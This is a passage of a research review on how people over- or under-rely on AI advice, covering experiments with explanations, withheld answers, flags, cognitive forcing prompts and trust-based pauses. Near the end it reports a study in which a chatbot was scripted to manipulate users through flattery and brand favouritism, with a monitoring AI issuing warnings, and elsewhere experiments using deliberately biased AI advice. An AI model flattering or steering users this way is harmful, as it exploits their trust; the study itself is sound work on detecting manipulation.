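People who already have a good idea of the answer can use the highlighted words to see where the AI went wrong, but someone torn between physician and surgeon has nothing to check the words against, however quickly they read them. Reducing effort is therefore not enough if people lack the knowledge to judge the explanation.

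This evidence comes from only 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong, and few of them were at either end of the scale. The effect of explanations on agreement with the AI depended significantly on difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = 0.118). The result also implies a modest role for explanations of this kind, since they help most with decisions people could easily make alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them where people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, as in content moderation.

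### Linking claims to evidence

A language model's answer can contain dozens of claims, and checking them all against the sources is slow. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface meant to make this easier. The interface splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims and links each one to matching claims and evidence in research papers. It also marks unsupported claims and lists relevant points that the papers make but the answer leaves out.

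NASA researchers and engineers took part without pay. Each edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. Participants could ask a chatbot about the papers as they worked. They edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an interface that linked the chatbot's sentences to passages in the papers. The table shows the averages for the 26 people in the analysis.

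| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 = draft left unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 |

People trusted the model significantly less with PaperTrail (p = 0.015, d = 0.44), but they did not edit its drafts significantly more (p = 0.313). Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that people became more cautious but didn't act on it because they had too little time and the interface was demanding.

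This fits the cost-benefit account. PaperTrail was meant to make checking easier, but people found it harder to use than ordinary links and reported the same workload. Participants were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also had little to gain from a better draft, since the papers were not their own and nobody was paying them. The links appeared in the chatbot's answers and not in the draft, so to check a sentence in the draft, participants still had to ask the chatbot about it or search the papers.

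The study measured reliance as the share of a draft's wording that people kept, so it can't show that PaperTrail left overreliance unchanged. Someone who checked a draft carefully and found nothing wrong would score 1, the same as someone who never read it. One participant, for example, made no edits but asked the chatbot questions to test its accuracy. Correcting a few false figures would hardly change the score, though it might be the most important edit.

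The sample is also small. With 26 people each trying both interfaces, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over half a standard deviation, so smaller changes in editing could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers excluded another 12 people who completed the study, for reasons such as rushing through the tasks without using the tools, entering gibberish or being put off by the delays. These exclusions make sense for judging the interface, but some of these people may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, which is the behaviour the cost-benefit account is meant to explain.

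### How much of cognitive forcing this explains

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that cognitive forcing functions work by making it take more time or effort to rely on the AI. This fits all three designs in the meal experiment. When advice is available only on demand, relying on it takes an extra click. When people have to answer first, they have already done the work that accepting the AI's answer would have saved. During a 30-second wait, people can't save time by accepting the AI's answer at once, and thinking about the meal takes no extra time. None of these designs makes the explanation easier to check, so the account predicts that people will rely on the AI less, but not that they will read its explanations more closely.

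Other results from the meal experiment are harder to explain by the effort of checking. Looking for a portion of rice in a photograph is easy, yet people with ordinary explanations missed it far more often than people working alone. Many seem to have skipped this check or let the AI's answer influence what they saw. People who enjoy thinking should also find checking easier, but with ordinary explanations they followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient more often than the others did. Careless answers among the others may account for some of that difference.

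Fok and Weld suggest that forcing functions might work better with explanations that are easy to verify, because people who stop to think would then have something useful to look at. Effort and habit may both contribute to overreliance. Comparing a long wait with a short reminder that people can dismiss immediately could help separate the two causes. The reminder interrupts people but adds little to the time or effort of accepting the AI's answer. If it reduced overreliance as much as the wait did, added time or effort would not be the main reason forcing works.

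## Giving the explanation and withholding the answer

People who see an AI's answer can take it and skip the explanation, but if they see only the explanation, they have to use it or do without help. In the three nutrition experiments of *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina tested whether withholding the answer makes people think harder about the explanation. They took the idea from research on navigation. One study they cite compared two navigation aids that showed people their position on a map, one of which also had arrows showing where to turn. People found their way equally well with both, but learned more about their surroundings without the arrows.

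### Three nutrition experiments

Participants saw two meals at a time and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. The test covered eight facts, with three questions on each. The first question measured what a person already knew, the second came with help, and the third measured what they had learned from it.

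Each experiment compared one AI design with two conditions without AI, and every participant experienced all three. In one of the conditions without AI, people learned only whether their answer was right. In the other, they also read a one-sentence explanation after answering. The simulated AI gave explanations of the same kind:

- In the first experiment (251 people), the AI's recommendation and explanation appeared with the question.
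- In the second (268 people), participants answered first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer.
- In the third (221 people), participants saw the explanation but no recommendation.

The researchers scored each improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

score = (later accuracy − first accuracy) / (1 − first accuracy)

Someone whose accuracy rises from 50% to 75% scores 0.5. If accuracy falls, the formula divides the change by the starting accuracy instead. The table shows the average scores.

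| | Recommendation and explanation | Own answer first, then both | Explanation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy while people had help** | | | |
| With the AI | 0.341 | 0.391 | 0.422 |
| No AI, told only right or wrong | 0.167 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| **Learning** | | | |
| With the AI | 0.206 | 0.121 | 0.342 |
| No AI, told only right or wrong | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.138 |
| No AI, explanation after answering | 0.325 | 0.354 | 0.320 |

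All three AI designs helped people choose the right meal. But only one, which gave an explanation without a recommendation, helped people learn significantly more than being told "right" or "wrong" did. People learned about as much from it as from getting an explanation after they answered. The researchers repeated the third experiment with new participants (the paper gives both 270 and 300) and found the same pattern.

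People who were told only "right" or "wrong" had positive scores, but they may not have learned anything. Each person had only two or three facts per condition. With two facts, someone who goes from one right answer to two gets a score of 1, but someone who goes from two to one gets only −0.5. A person who is right 70% of the time and learns nothing would therefore average about 0.08. It is more useful to compare the conditions within the same experiment.

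### What learning shows about reading

Gajos and Mamykina measured learning because it is hard to observe how deeply someone processes an explanation, and the available questionnaires were designed for courses and classrooms, where learning is the main goal. Someone who copies the AI's answer gets the current question right without reading the reason. But they must have taken in the fact about avocados to do better on a later question about a different meal with avocado. Psychologists call this deep processing, in which people analyse new information and connect it with what they know.

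Learning is good evidence that people processed an explanation, but a lack of learning is weaker evidence that they didn't. They may have read the sentence carefully and forgotten it, or already known the fact. Forgetting can't fully explain the lack of learning, because people did learn from such sentences when they read them after answering without AI. But in that case they were also told whether their answer was right. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to feedback on their own performance than to optional information, or to human experts than to an AI.

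The meal experiment did not show whether people who answer first read the AI's explanation more closely. In the nutrition test, people who answered first often switched to the right answer after seeing the advice, but they didn't learn from it. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may reduce overreliance because people think more about what they already know, rather than because they combine it with what the AI tells them.

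The three AI designs never appeared in the same experiment, so the comparison is indirect. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers from Mechanical Turk. The replication used only volunteers, so the difference in recruitment probably doesn't explain the result. The screens also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended meal in the other designs.

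The missing answer was also easy to work out. If only one of the two meals contains avocado, a sentence about avocados and fat nearly reveals the answer. This helps explain why people did so well without a recommendation. With ten possible treatments for a patient, a single sentence would rarely be enough to identify the answer, and the AI would have to guess which alternatives the doctor had in mind.

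The experiments did not measure overreliance, because the AI was always right. Participants who chose the wrong meal after seeing a recommendation had rejected good advice, but the published scores don't show how often this happened. Learning from an explanation is also different from checking it. If the AI had made a false claim about avocados, the people who thought about it most deeply might have remembered it best. The fact-checking experiment described at the start did include wrong AI judgements, and in those cases seeing only the AI's evidence did not clearly hurt people.

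People who enjoy thinking hard learned more than others from explanations given without an answer. Combining the third experiment with its replication, Gajos and Mamykina found an average learning score of 0.388 among people with a high Need for Cognition and 0.255 among the others (p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ significantly when the explanation came after their own answer. People given only an explanation have to work out the answer themselves, and some are more willing to do that than others.

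### Flags and questions

An AI can also report what it detects without telling people what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They had to send medical help, or call the police if they thought he might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

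One group had no AI. The others got advice from a language model, which the researchers had trained either to treat all the men alike or to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). The version with flags showed nothing when the model would have recommended medical help.

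Without AI, neither clinicians nor the other participants called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men. The table shows the results with AI as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and 2 means the odds of calling the police doubled.

| Effect on the odds of calling the police | Clinicians, recommendation | Clinicians, flag | Others, recommendation | Others, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
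| **Biased AI** | | | | |
| Man is African-American | 1.54 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Man is Muslim | 1.49 | 0.79 | 1.72 | 0.83 |
| AI suggests the police | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.82 | 0.99 |
| **Unbiased AI** | | | | |
| AI suggests the police | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.87 | 1.18 |

All the effects of recommendations in the table are statistically significant, but the only significant effect of a flag is the 1.57 for clinicians with the unbiased AI. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people enough freedom to correct the AI's mistakes.

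Flags had no detectable influence on people without clinical training, whether the AI was biased or not, so the flags may have protected them from the biased AI simply in the way that switching it off would have. The clinicians seem to have been more selective, since they responded to flags from the unbiased AI and not to those from the biased one. But even this difference is uncertain, because a rough comparison of the two odds ratios, based on their published confidence intervals, gives a p-value of about 0.05.

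The experiment measured whether people treated the men equally, not whether each decision was right, so it can't show how much underreliance the flags caused. But it shows that flags weakened the influence of the unbiased AI too. The flags also didn't explain why the AI raised them. The study therefore provides evidence about the effect of removing an instruction, but not about whether an explanation would have helped people decide which flags to take seriously.

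Turning the explanation into a question is another way to avoid giving a verdict. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. In an example shown in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, the repeal of one British bill is given as evidence that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that other government action would fail too, rather than calling the argument invalid.

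People who saw such questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people who got no feedback or people who saw ordinary explanations from an AI that was always right. This suggests that a question can make people do some of the reasoning that an explanation would give them. But the question about the British bill strongly hints that the answer is no. Unless the AI asks equally sceptical questions about sound arguments, people can take the question as a sign that something is wrong. Someone who became suspicious of every statement would also catch more of the flawed ones, but would reject sound ones too.

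When an AI is wrong, its questions could also mislead people, for example by raising doubt about a valid argument. Microsoft recommends using questions to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's intended users.

### Leaving out the conclusion or part of the reason

Bo and colleagues removed the answer from a chatbot's advice and measured both kinds of mistake. Their 400 participants answered two difficult law-school test questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question before and after reading the advice. The advice on the law-school questions was right half the time.

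For about 100 of these people, the chatbot left out its conclusion. On the law-school questions, it argued for one of the five options without saying which. For the jars, it showed a calculation without the last step. The table compares this with ordinary advice, using only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. Advice about a jar counts as helpful if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate.

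| | Answer stated | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Law-school questions** | | |
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 58% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 37% |
| **Jars, any move towards the advice** | | |
| When the advice was helpful | 91% | 67% |
| When the advice was unhelpful | 85% | 57% |
| **Jars, more than halfway to the advice** | | |
| When the advice was helpful | 80% | 45% |
| When the advice was unhelpful | 61% | 45% |

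On the law-school questions, leaving out the answer reduced overreliance from 56% to 37%, a statistically significant drop. Underreliance rose from 34% to 42%, though this could be due to chance. With the jars, if any move towards the advice counts as relying on it, overreliance fell from 85% to 57% and underreliance rose from 9% to 33%. Both of these changes were statistically significant.

Whether people became better at telling good advice from bad depends on the task and the measure. On the law-school questions, the gap between following right and wrong advice grew from 10 points to 21. With the jars, the gap grew from 6 points to 10 if any move counts as following the advice, but shrank from 19 points to zero if only a move of more than halfway counts. Bo and colleagues used the ratio of the two rates instead, and found no significant changes in it. People seem mainly to have followed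 the advice less, whether it was good or bad.

Bo and colleagues suggest that many people thought the last step of the jar calculation wasn't worth the effort. When the answer is missing, people have to work out what the AI is recommending before they can check it. Someone who is happy with their own estimate can ignore the advice.

A much simpler measure, a reminder to verify the information shown with the chatbot's answer, did at least as well on the law-school questions. People who saw the reminder followed right advice 71% of the time and wrong advice 44% of the time, and their ratio was significantly better than that of people who saw ordinary advice (p = 0.04). A reminder adds almost no effort, so this is some evidence that interrupting a habit can help by itself. But this was only one positive result among many comparisons, and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for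 the jars. Everyone in the experiment also answered before seeing any advice, so even the group with ordinary advice had gone through a forcing step.

An AI can also leave out part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for shortest paths and 210 who worked on grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, but less than full ones did.

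This result makes sense if the full explanation is easy to check. Suppose an AI proposes a route with ten stretches, one of which is wrong, and hides three of them at random. The mistake is visible only 70% of the time. Otherwise, people have to fill the gap themselves to discover it, which is work the explanation was supposed to save them. Grammar can be similar, since a fluent speaker can often judge a proposed correction with less effort than it takes to find the error. Hiding part of an explanation therefore removes something people could have used to check the answer, whereas withholding only the answer makes them use the explanation.

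Leaving out part of an explanation would do less harm if the explanation were persuasive but hard to check. Part of a misleading argument may persuade fewer people than all of it, and the rest would not have helped them find the error. Shortest-path and grammar tasks don't test this well, because people can check at least some of the AI's work in both.

### Evidence for and against several options

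All these designs still start from one answer the AI has chosen. In the nutrition test, the explanation pointed to one meal, and Bo and colleagues' chatbot argued for one option. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes "evaluative AI", which would instead help people examine their own ideas.

Miller compares two imaginary friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always says what you should do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and then gives the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. This is weak evidence of what people would choose at work, especially since the names make it obvious which friend is supposed to be better.

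His example of evaluative AI is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It covers seven possible diagnoses and highlights three as likely, without ranking them. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support this diagnosis, while the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can look at the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

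Miller argues that this is closer to how experts think. They usually have a good first idea and then test it, so a tool should help them test it rather than replace it. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from those who quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. An ordinary explanation helps little with this because it gives only reasons to accept the AI's answer.

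Miller makes the same objection to cognitive forcing, which he describes as Bluster pausing before he speaks. After the pause, people still get one answer and an argument for it. He also warns against treating quick, intuitive thinking as a fault.

Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that comparing several options takes more mental effort. He hopes people will engage more because they control which options to examine. In his example, the doctor may also never ask about the right diagnosis if the tool leaves it off its list of three. A shortlist is less restrictive than a single recommendation, but people can still rely on it too much.

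Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the proposal with 290 people in Britain. In each puzzle, participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present among them. Some words were chosen to suggest a theme that wasn't present. The AI's scripted output, taken from GPT-4, was right 70% of the time. Participants judged ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

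One group had no AI, and another saw only a recommendation. A third saw a recommendation with an explanation, and a fourth saw a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation, as Miller had proposed.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller therefore used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. H is the share of themes really present that a person accepts, and F is the share of false themes that the person accepts:

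sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose one person accepts 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones, and another accepts 80% and 42%. They have nearly the same sensitivity, about 1.05, and make about the same number of errors if real and false themes are equally common. But the first person's threshold is 0 and the second's is −0.32, so the second accepts themes on weaker evidence. In a criminal investigation, someone with the lower threshold would miss fewer guilty people but accuse more innocent ones.

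| Design | Threshold compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Benk and Miller call the lower thresholds a "hidden bias" caused by recommendations. The shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. The thresholds measure how readily people said that a theme was present, not how readily they agreed with the AI, so the larger shift is not clear evidence that explanations make people less critical. The explanation may have pointed out words that seemed to fit the theme.

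It is also unclear whether the shift made people's judgement worse. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with an estimated threshold of 1.16. If real and false themes are equally common and missing a theme is as bad as a false alarm, the ideal threshold is 0, so a small step towards it is an improvement. A lower threshold is a problem where false alarms are especially harmful, as in the criminal investigation.

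The advantage of withholding the recommendation is uncertain too. The thresholds with evidence alone and with a recommendation alone differ by 0.10, less than twice the standard error of 0.06 for each group's comparison with no AI. Sensitivity improved between the two rounds in every group, and most in the group that saw no recommendation. This fits Gajos and Mamykina's finding that people learn more when they have to reach the answer themselves. But Benk and Miller don't report how often people rejected right recommendations or accepted wrong ones, so their experiment can't show whether evaluative AI reduces overreliance without increasing underreliance.

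### The cost in time and right answers

The chatbot's answer is often right, so withholding it can also do harm. Bo and colleagues' figures for the law-school questions allow a rough estimate of the harm and the benefit. People answered 36% of these questions correctly before seeing any advice. If the advice is right, 64 people in 100 can gain from following it, and about 5 fewer of them (8% of 64) do so when the chatbot leaves out the answer. If the advice is wrong, 36 people in 100 started with the right answer, and about 7 more of them (19% of 36) keep it when the chatbot leaves out its own.

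Leaving out the answer would therefore raise accuracy by about one point if the AI is right half the time, which is consistent with the study's finding of no significant difference. If the AI is right 80% of the time, leaving out the answer would lower accuracy by almost three points. This calculation assumes that people are equally willing to switch answers whether their first one was right or wrong. It also assumes that the rise in underreliance is real, which is statistically uncertain.

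Withholding the answer also usually takes more time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision when they explored the evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the final step nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate. Miller recommends evaluative AI for decisions that are important, fairly rare and not urgent. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) also describes it as suited to medicine, law and critical infrastructure, if people have time to explore the options.

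Emergency medicine fits only part of this description, because the decisions are important but urgent. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff who treat injured patients. In 12 simulated cases, the participants had limited time to decide whether a patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They worked on some cases without AI, on others with an AI's summary of the patient information, and on the rest with a summary and a recommendation, which was occasionally wrong.

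Participants were significantly more likely to decide correctly with the summary and recommendation than without AI. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions. This supports the objection that people make fewer correct decisions when an AI withholds its recommendation. But the two AI designs did not differ significantly, and with only 35 participants, the experiment could have been too small to detect a useful effect of the summary.

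Neither AI design slowed decisions. The summary filled in as the case unfolded, so people could use it while still gathering information. The recommendation came at the end, when many had already made up their minds, and Mastrianni and colleagues think it often worked as a forcing function by making people reconsider. Overall, participants preferred having the recommendation, but some thought it lacked nuance or might bias them. Timing the recommendation this way would be harder in a real emergency, because information about the patient keeps changing and there is no set point when the case is complete.

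## Later tests of cognitive forcing in medicine and AI-assisted writing

The AI's mistakes in the meal experiment were visible in a photograph. Other experiments have tested whether making people stop and think also helps when mistakes are harder to see, as in a diagnosis or a long piece of writing.

### A checklist for doctors

Researchers have also tested cognitive forcing in medicine without AI. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) ran a randomised trial of a checklist called SLOW. The name is a reminder to slow down, and its letters stand for four prompts: "Sure?", "Look/Lacking/Link", "Opposite" and "Worst case scenario". Considering the opposite, for example, should stop doctors from anchoring on their first idea.

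Doctors and medical students solved ten written cases online, each designed to trigger a particular bias. Half of the participants had to work through the checklist after each case before continuing. Everyone had unlimited time but saw a timer counting up, which put them under some pressure.

People with the checklist solved 2.8 of the ten cases on average, and people without it solved 3.1 (p = 0.49). The checklist made no significant difference on any case. Both groups together got about 70% of their answers wrong, with error rates ranging from 32% for the easiest case, which tested whether people favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind, to 99% for the hardest, which tested whether they consider how common a condition is.

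O'Sullivan and Schofield wanted about 168 participants for their trial, but most of the 300 people who signed up dropped out early or rushed through the cases, so the analysis covers about 75. The results are still evidence against a large benefit. The researchers had hoped the checklist would add one right answer in ten, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer right answers to 0.45 more.

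The checklist doesn't seem to have slowed people down either. Those who used it spent an average of 24.5 minutes on the cases, and the others spent 22.7 minutes, but the difference was not significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether people simply clicked through the prompts.

O'Sullivan and Schofield also interviewed 20 other doctors and students, who thought aloud as they worked on the cases. The 15 who used the checklist were somewhat more likely to change their minds, and often proposed safer plans even when their diagnosis was no better. People may take a checklist more seriously when an interviewer is listening, so the checklist could still help those who really use it. But the interviews were not a randomised comparison, and the researchers concluded there was too little evidence to recommend the checklist.

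### Biased advice about psychiatric patients

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023) noted that nobody had explored how forcing affects AI-assisted decisions in psychiatric care. Vejandla and others have since explored this in an experiment where 373 people judged the risk of violence in mental health emergencies with recommendations from a biased AI. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that three forcing interventions failed to reduce the effect of the AI's bias on people's decisions, particularly among those with a low Need for Cognition.

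This fits Buçinca and colleagues' concern that forcing mainly helps people who already enjoy thinking. Bias may also be harder to notice than a missing ingredient. If an AI recommends calling the police more often for one group of patients than for another with the same symptoms, each recommendation can look reasonable, and spending longer on one patient doesn't provide another to compare. Removing the recommendation may work better than adding time to think. In the crisis-hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, a biased AI had no detectable influence when it flagged a risk of violence without recommending a call to the police.

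Forcing functions are also meant to make people use the AI's explanation, but doctors may not gain much from it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients described on a computer. An AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors who said they found the explanations useful were no more or less influenced by them than other doctors.

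*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Neither experiment included a forcing function, but if an explanation adds little to a recommendation, making doctors study it more closely may not help much.

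### Choosing meals for a person with diabetes

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) compared six decision aids in a task similar to those in the earlier nutrition experiments. The 108 participants, who had no medical expertise in diabetes, judged which of two meals would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. They answered each of 20 questions three times, first alone, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with one of the aids as well.

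The table is based on the published counts of how people's answers changed when they saw the recommendation, before they saw any aid.

| | AI was right (1,674 answers) | AI was wrong (486 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Right when answering alone | 71% | 42% |
| Right after seeing the recommendation | 80% | 26% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 42% | 46% |

Everyone had already answered once, which is itself a forcing step, but those who disagreed with the AI still switched to its answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Participants' overall accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, while the AI was right 77.5% of the time.

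Forcing had little chance of helping here. On the questions the AI got wrong, people working alone were right only 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Even if a forcing function had made everyone keep their own answer whenever the AI was wrong, overall accuracy would have risen only to 71%. People in the meal experiment were much better at judging without the AI. Those working alone picked the right ingredient from about ten options in half of the meals the AI got wrong.

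The six aids were:

- a written explanation
- labels naming the foods the AI had recognised in the pictures
- the AI's confidence, with an estimate of the participant's own
- a request for participants to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's
- questions from the AI about the meals
- a chart of the AI's and the participant's past accuracy

Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.004), but asking people to enter their confidence (p = 0.674) or asking them questions (p = 0.302) did not. Chen and colleagues suggest that prompts to reflect can take effort without improving decisions.

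This evidence is weak. Only 18 people saw each aid, too few to detect anything but a large effect. No group answered a third time without an aid, so some of the improvement may have come from having another chance to think. The paper is also inconsistent about the questions. According to one passage, they made people significantly better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, but according to another, the opposite is true.

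Some participants noticed obvious mistakes. One saw that the AI had reported pizza on a plate that had none, and felt inclined to choose the other meal. But an AI can misidentify a food and still recommend the better meal.

### Questioning an AI's plan

An AI may plan its steps before it writes a report or an essay. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether cognitive forcing helps people find mistakes in these plans. They asked 214 people in Britain and the United States to review five pieces of AI-assisted writing, including an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay and a news summary. The researchers had used GPT-4o to prepare a plan and a finished draft for each piece.

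Three of the plans contained a mistake, which carried over into the draft. One had a wrong step, one left out an essential step, and one included irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed one of the following tasks, then rated it again and wrote feedback:

- **Assumptions:** People picked at least one step in the plan and said what the AI had probably assumed. They could choose from a list or write their own answer.
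- **What-if:** People picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** People completed the assumptions prompt and then the what-if prompt.
- **Neither:** People only clicked a button to proceed.

The researchers counted feedback as accurate if it identified the mistake or correctly found none. They used the three plans with mistakes to measure overreliance and the two without to measure underreliance.

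| | Best result | Worst result | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feedback | Assumptions | What-if | Assumptions better than what-if (p = 0.04) |
| Overreliance | Assumptions | What-if | Assumptions lower than what-if (p = 0.008) |
| Underreliance | Assumptions | Neither | None |
| Mental demand of the prompt | Assumptions | What-if and both, about equal | Assumptions lower than both (p = 0.01) |

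The published test statistics imply that the assumptions and what-if groups differed by roughly 10 percentage points in accuracy and 15 to 20 points in overreliance. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39).

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively. In these comparisons, one prompt did better than another, but none was significantly better than a simple button with no prompt on accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

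A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the simple comparison. The odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). People were also more accurate on plans with mistakes in this analysis, but less accurate on them in the simple comparison.

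The two published analyses contradict each other, so it remains uncertain whether the assumptions prompt works better than no prompt. This may be because the second analysis accidentally predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. If so, the second analysis would be good evidence that the prompt works better.

People who completed both prompts did not give significantly better or worse feedback than people who completed one. The two prompts may have overlapped too much for the second to add anything. The what-if prompt was meant to make people imagine alternatives, but in separate interviews with 12 people, many used it to double-check the plan's logic, much as they used the assumptions prompt. Completing both also took more mental effort than completing the assumptions prompt alone, which may have left less attention for the draft.

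The what-if prompt also seems less suited to finding these mistakes. Imagining that a step fails can show why the step matters, but it doesn't show whether it is the right step or point people to missing steps. The assumptions prompt was more useful to one interviewee, who had been unsure how to start checking a draft. While answering it, this person noticed that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information the task didn't provide.

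The assumptions prompt also included a list of possible assumptions that GPT-4o had written for each step, while the what-if prompt used a fixed template. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from this extra information rather than from the kind of thinking each prompt encouraged.

People rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, although their feedback was no more accurate. The doctors and students in the SLOW interviews also liked a checklist that made no measurable difference in the trial. Asking people which forcing function they find helpful therefore seems an unreliable way to choose one.

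### Warnings with and without a written response

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a more demanding intervention brought no clear benefit. They asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at set points, for example by flattering them or favouring a particular brand. Some people received a warning when a separate AI monitoring the conversation detected manipulation, and others also had to write a response to the warning. Two further groups learned about the chatbot's tactics beforehand.

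| | Followed the manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| No warning | 71.7% |
| Warning | 53.7% |
| Warning with a written response | 63.0% |

The simple warning significantly reduced how often people followed these recommendations (p = 0.004). The warning with a written response did not differ significantly from either no warning (p = 0.147) or the simple warning (p = 0.194). With 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that writing a response made the warning less effective, but it gives no sign that writing one helped. It also measured only responses to manipulative recommendations, so the warnings may have made people less likely to follow good advice too.

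Bo and colleagues' short reminder also did at least as well as a more demanding design on the law-school questions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from an AI in a simulated medical task. Participants judged whether tissue samples contained more dark or light cells, so anyone who took the warning seriously could check the AI's answer by looking at the sample.

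### A pause only when trust is high

A forcing function that appears with every decision wastes time when people would have judged the advice well without it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) used one only when people reported high trust in the AI.

Doctors' trust in an AI was related to how they used its advice. They diagnosed fictional patients with help from a simulated AI and rated their trust in it after each case. When the AI was wrong and they disagreed with it, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These are correlations, so they don't show that trust caused the differences.

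The researchers tested the pause on people without medical training, who answered two-option school science questions. Each person first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was above 8, on the next question they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making a final decision. Each version of the experiment had 30 participants.

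Srinivasan and Thomason report that the pause reduced overreliance and improved accuracy when trust was high. In another version, people whose trust was below 5 saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the AI's answer. The message was meant to make them take the answer more seriously, but it did not improve their decisions. The pause that helped came after the AI's answer, when people could compare it with their own.

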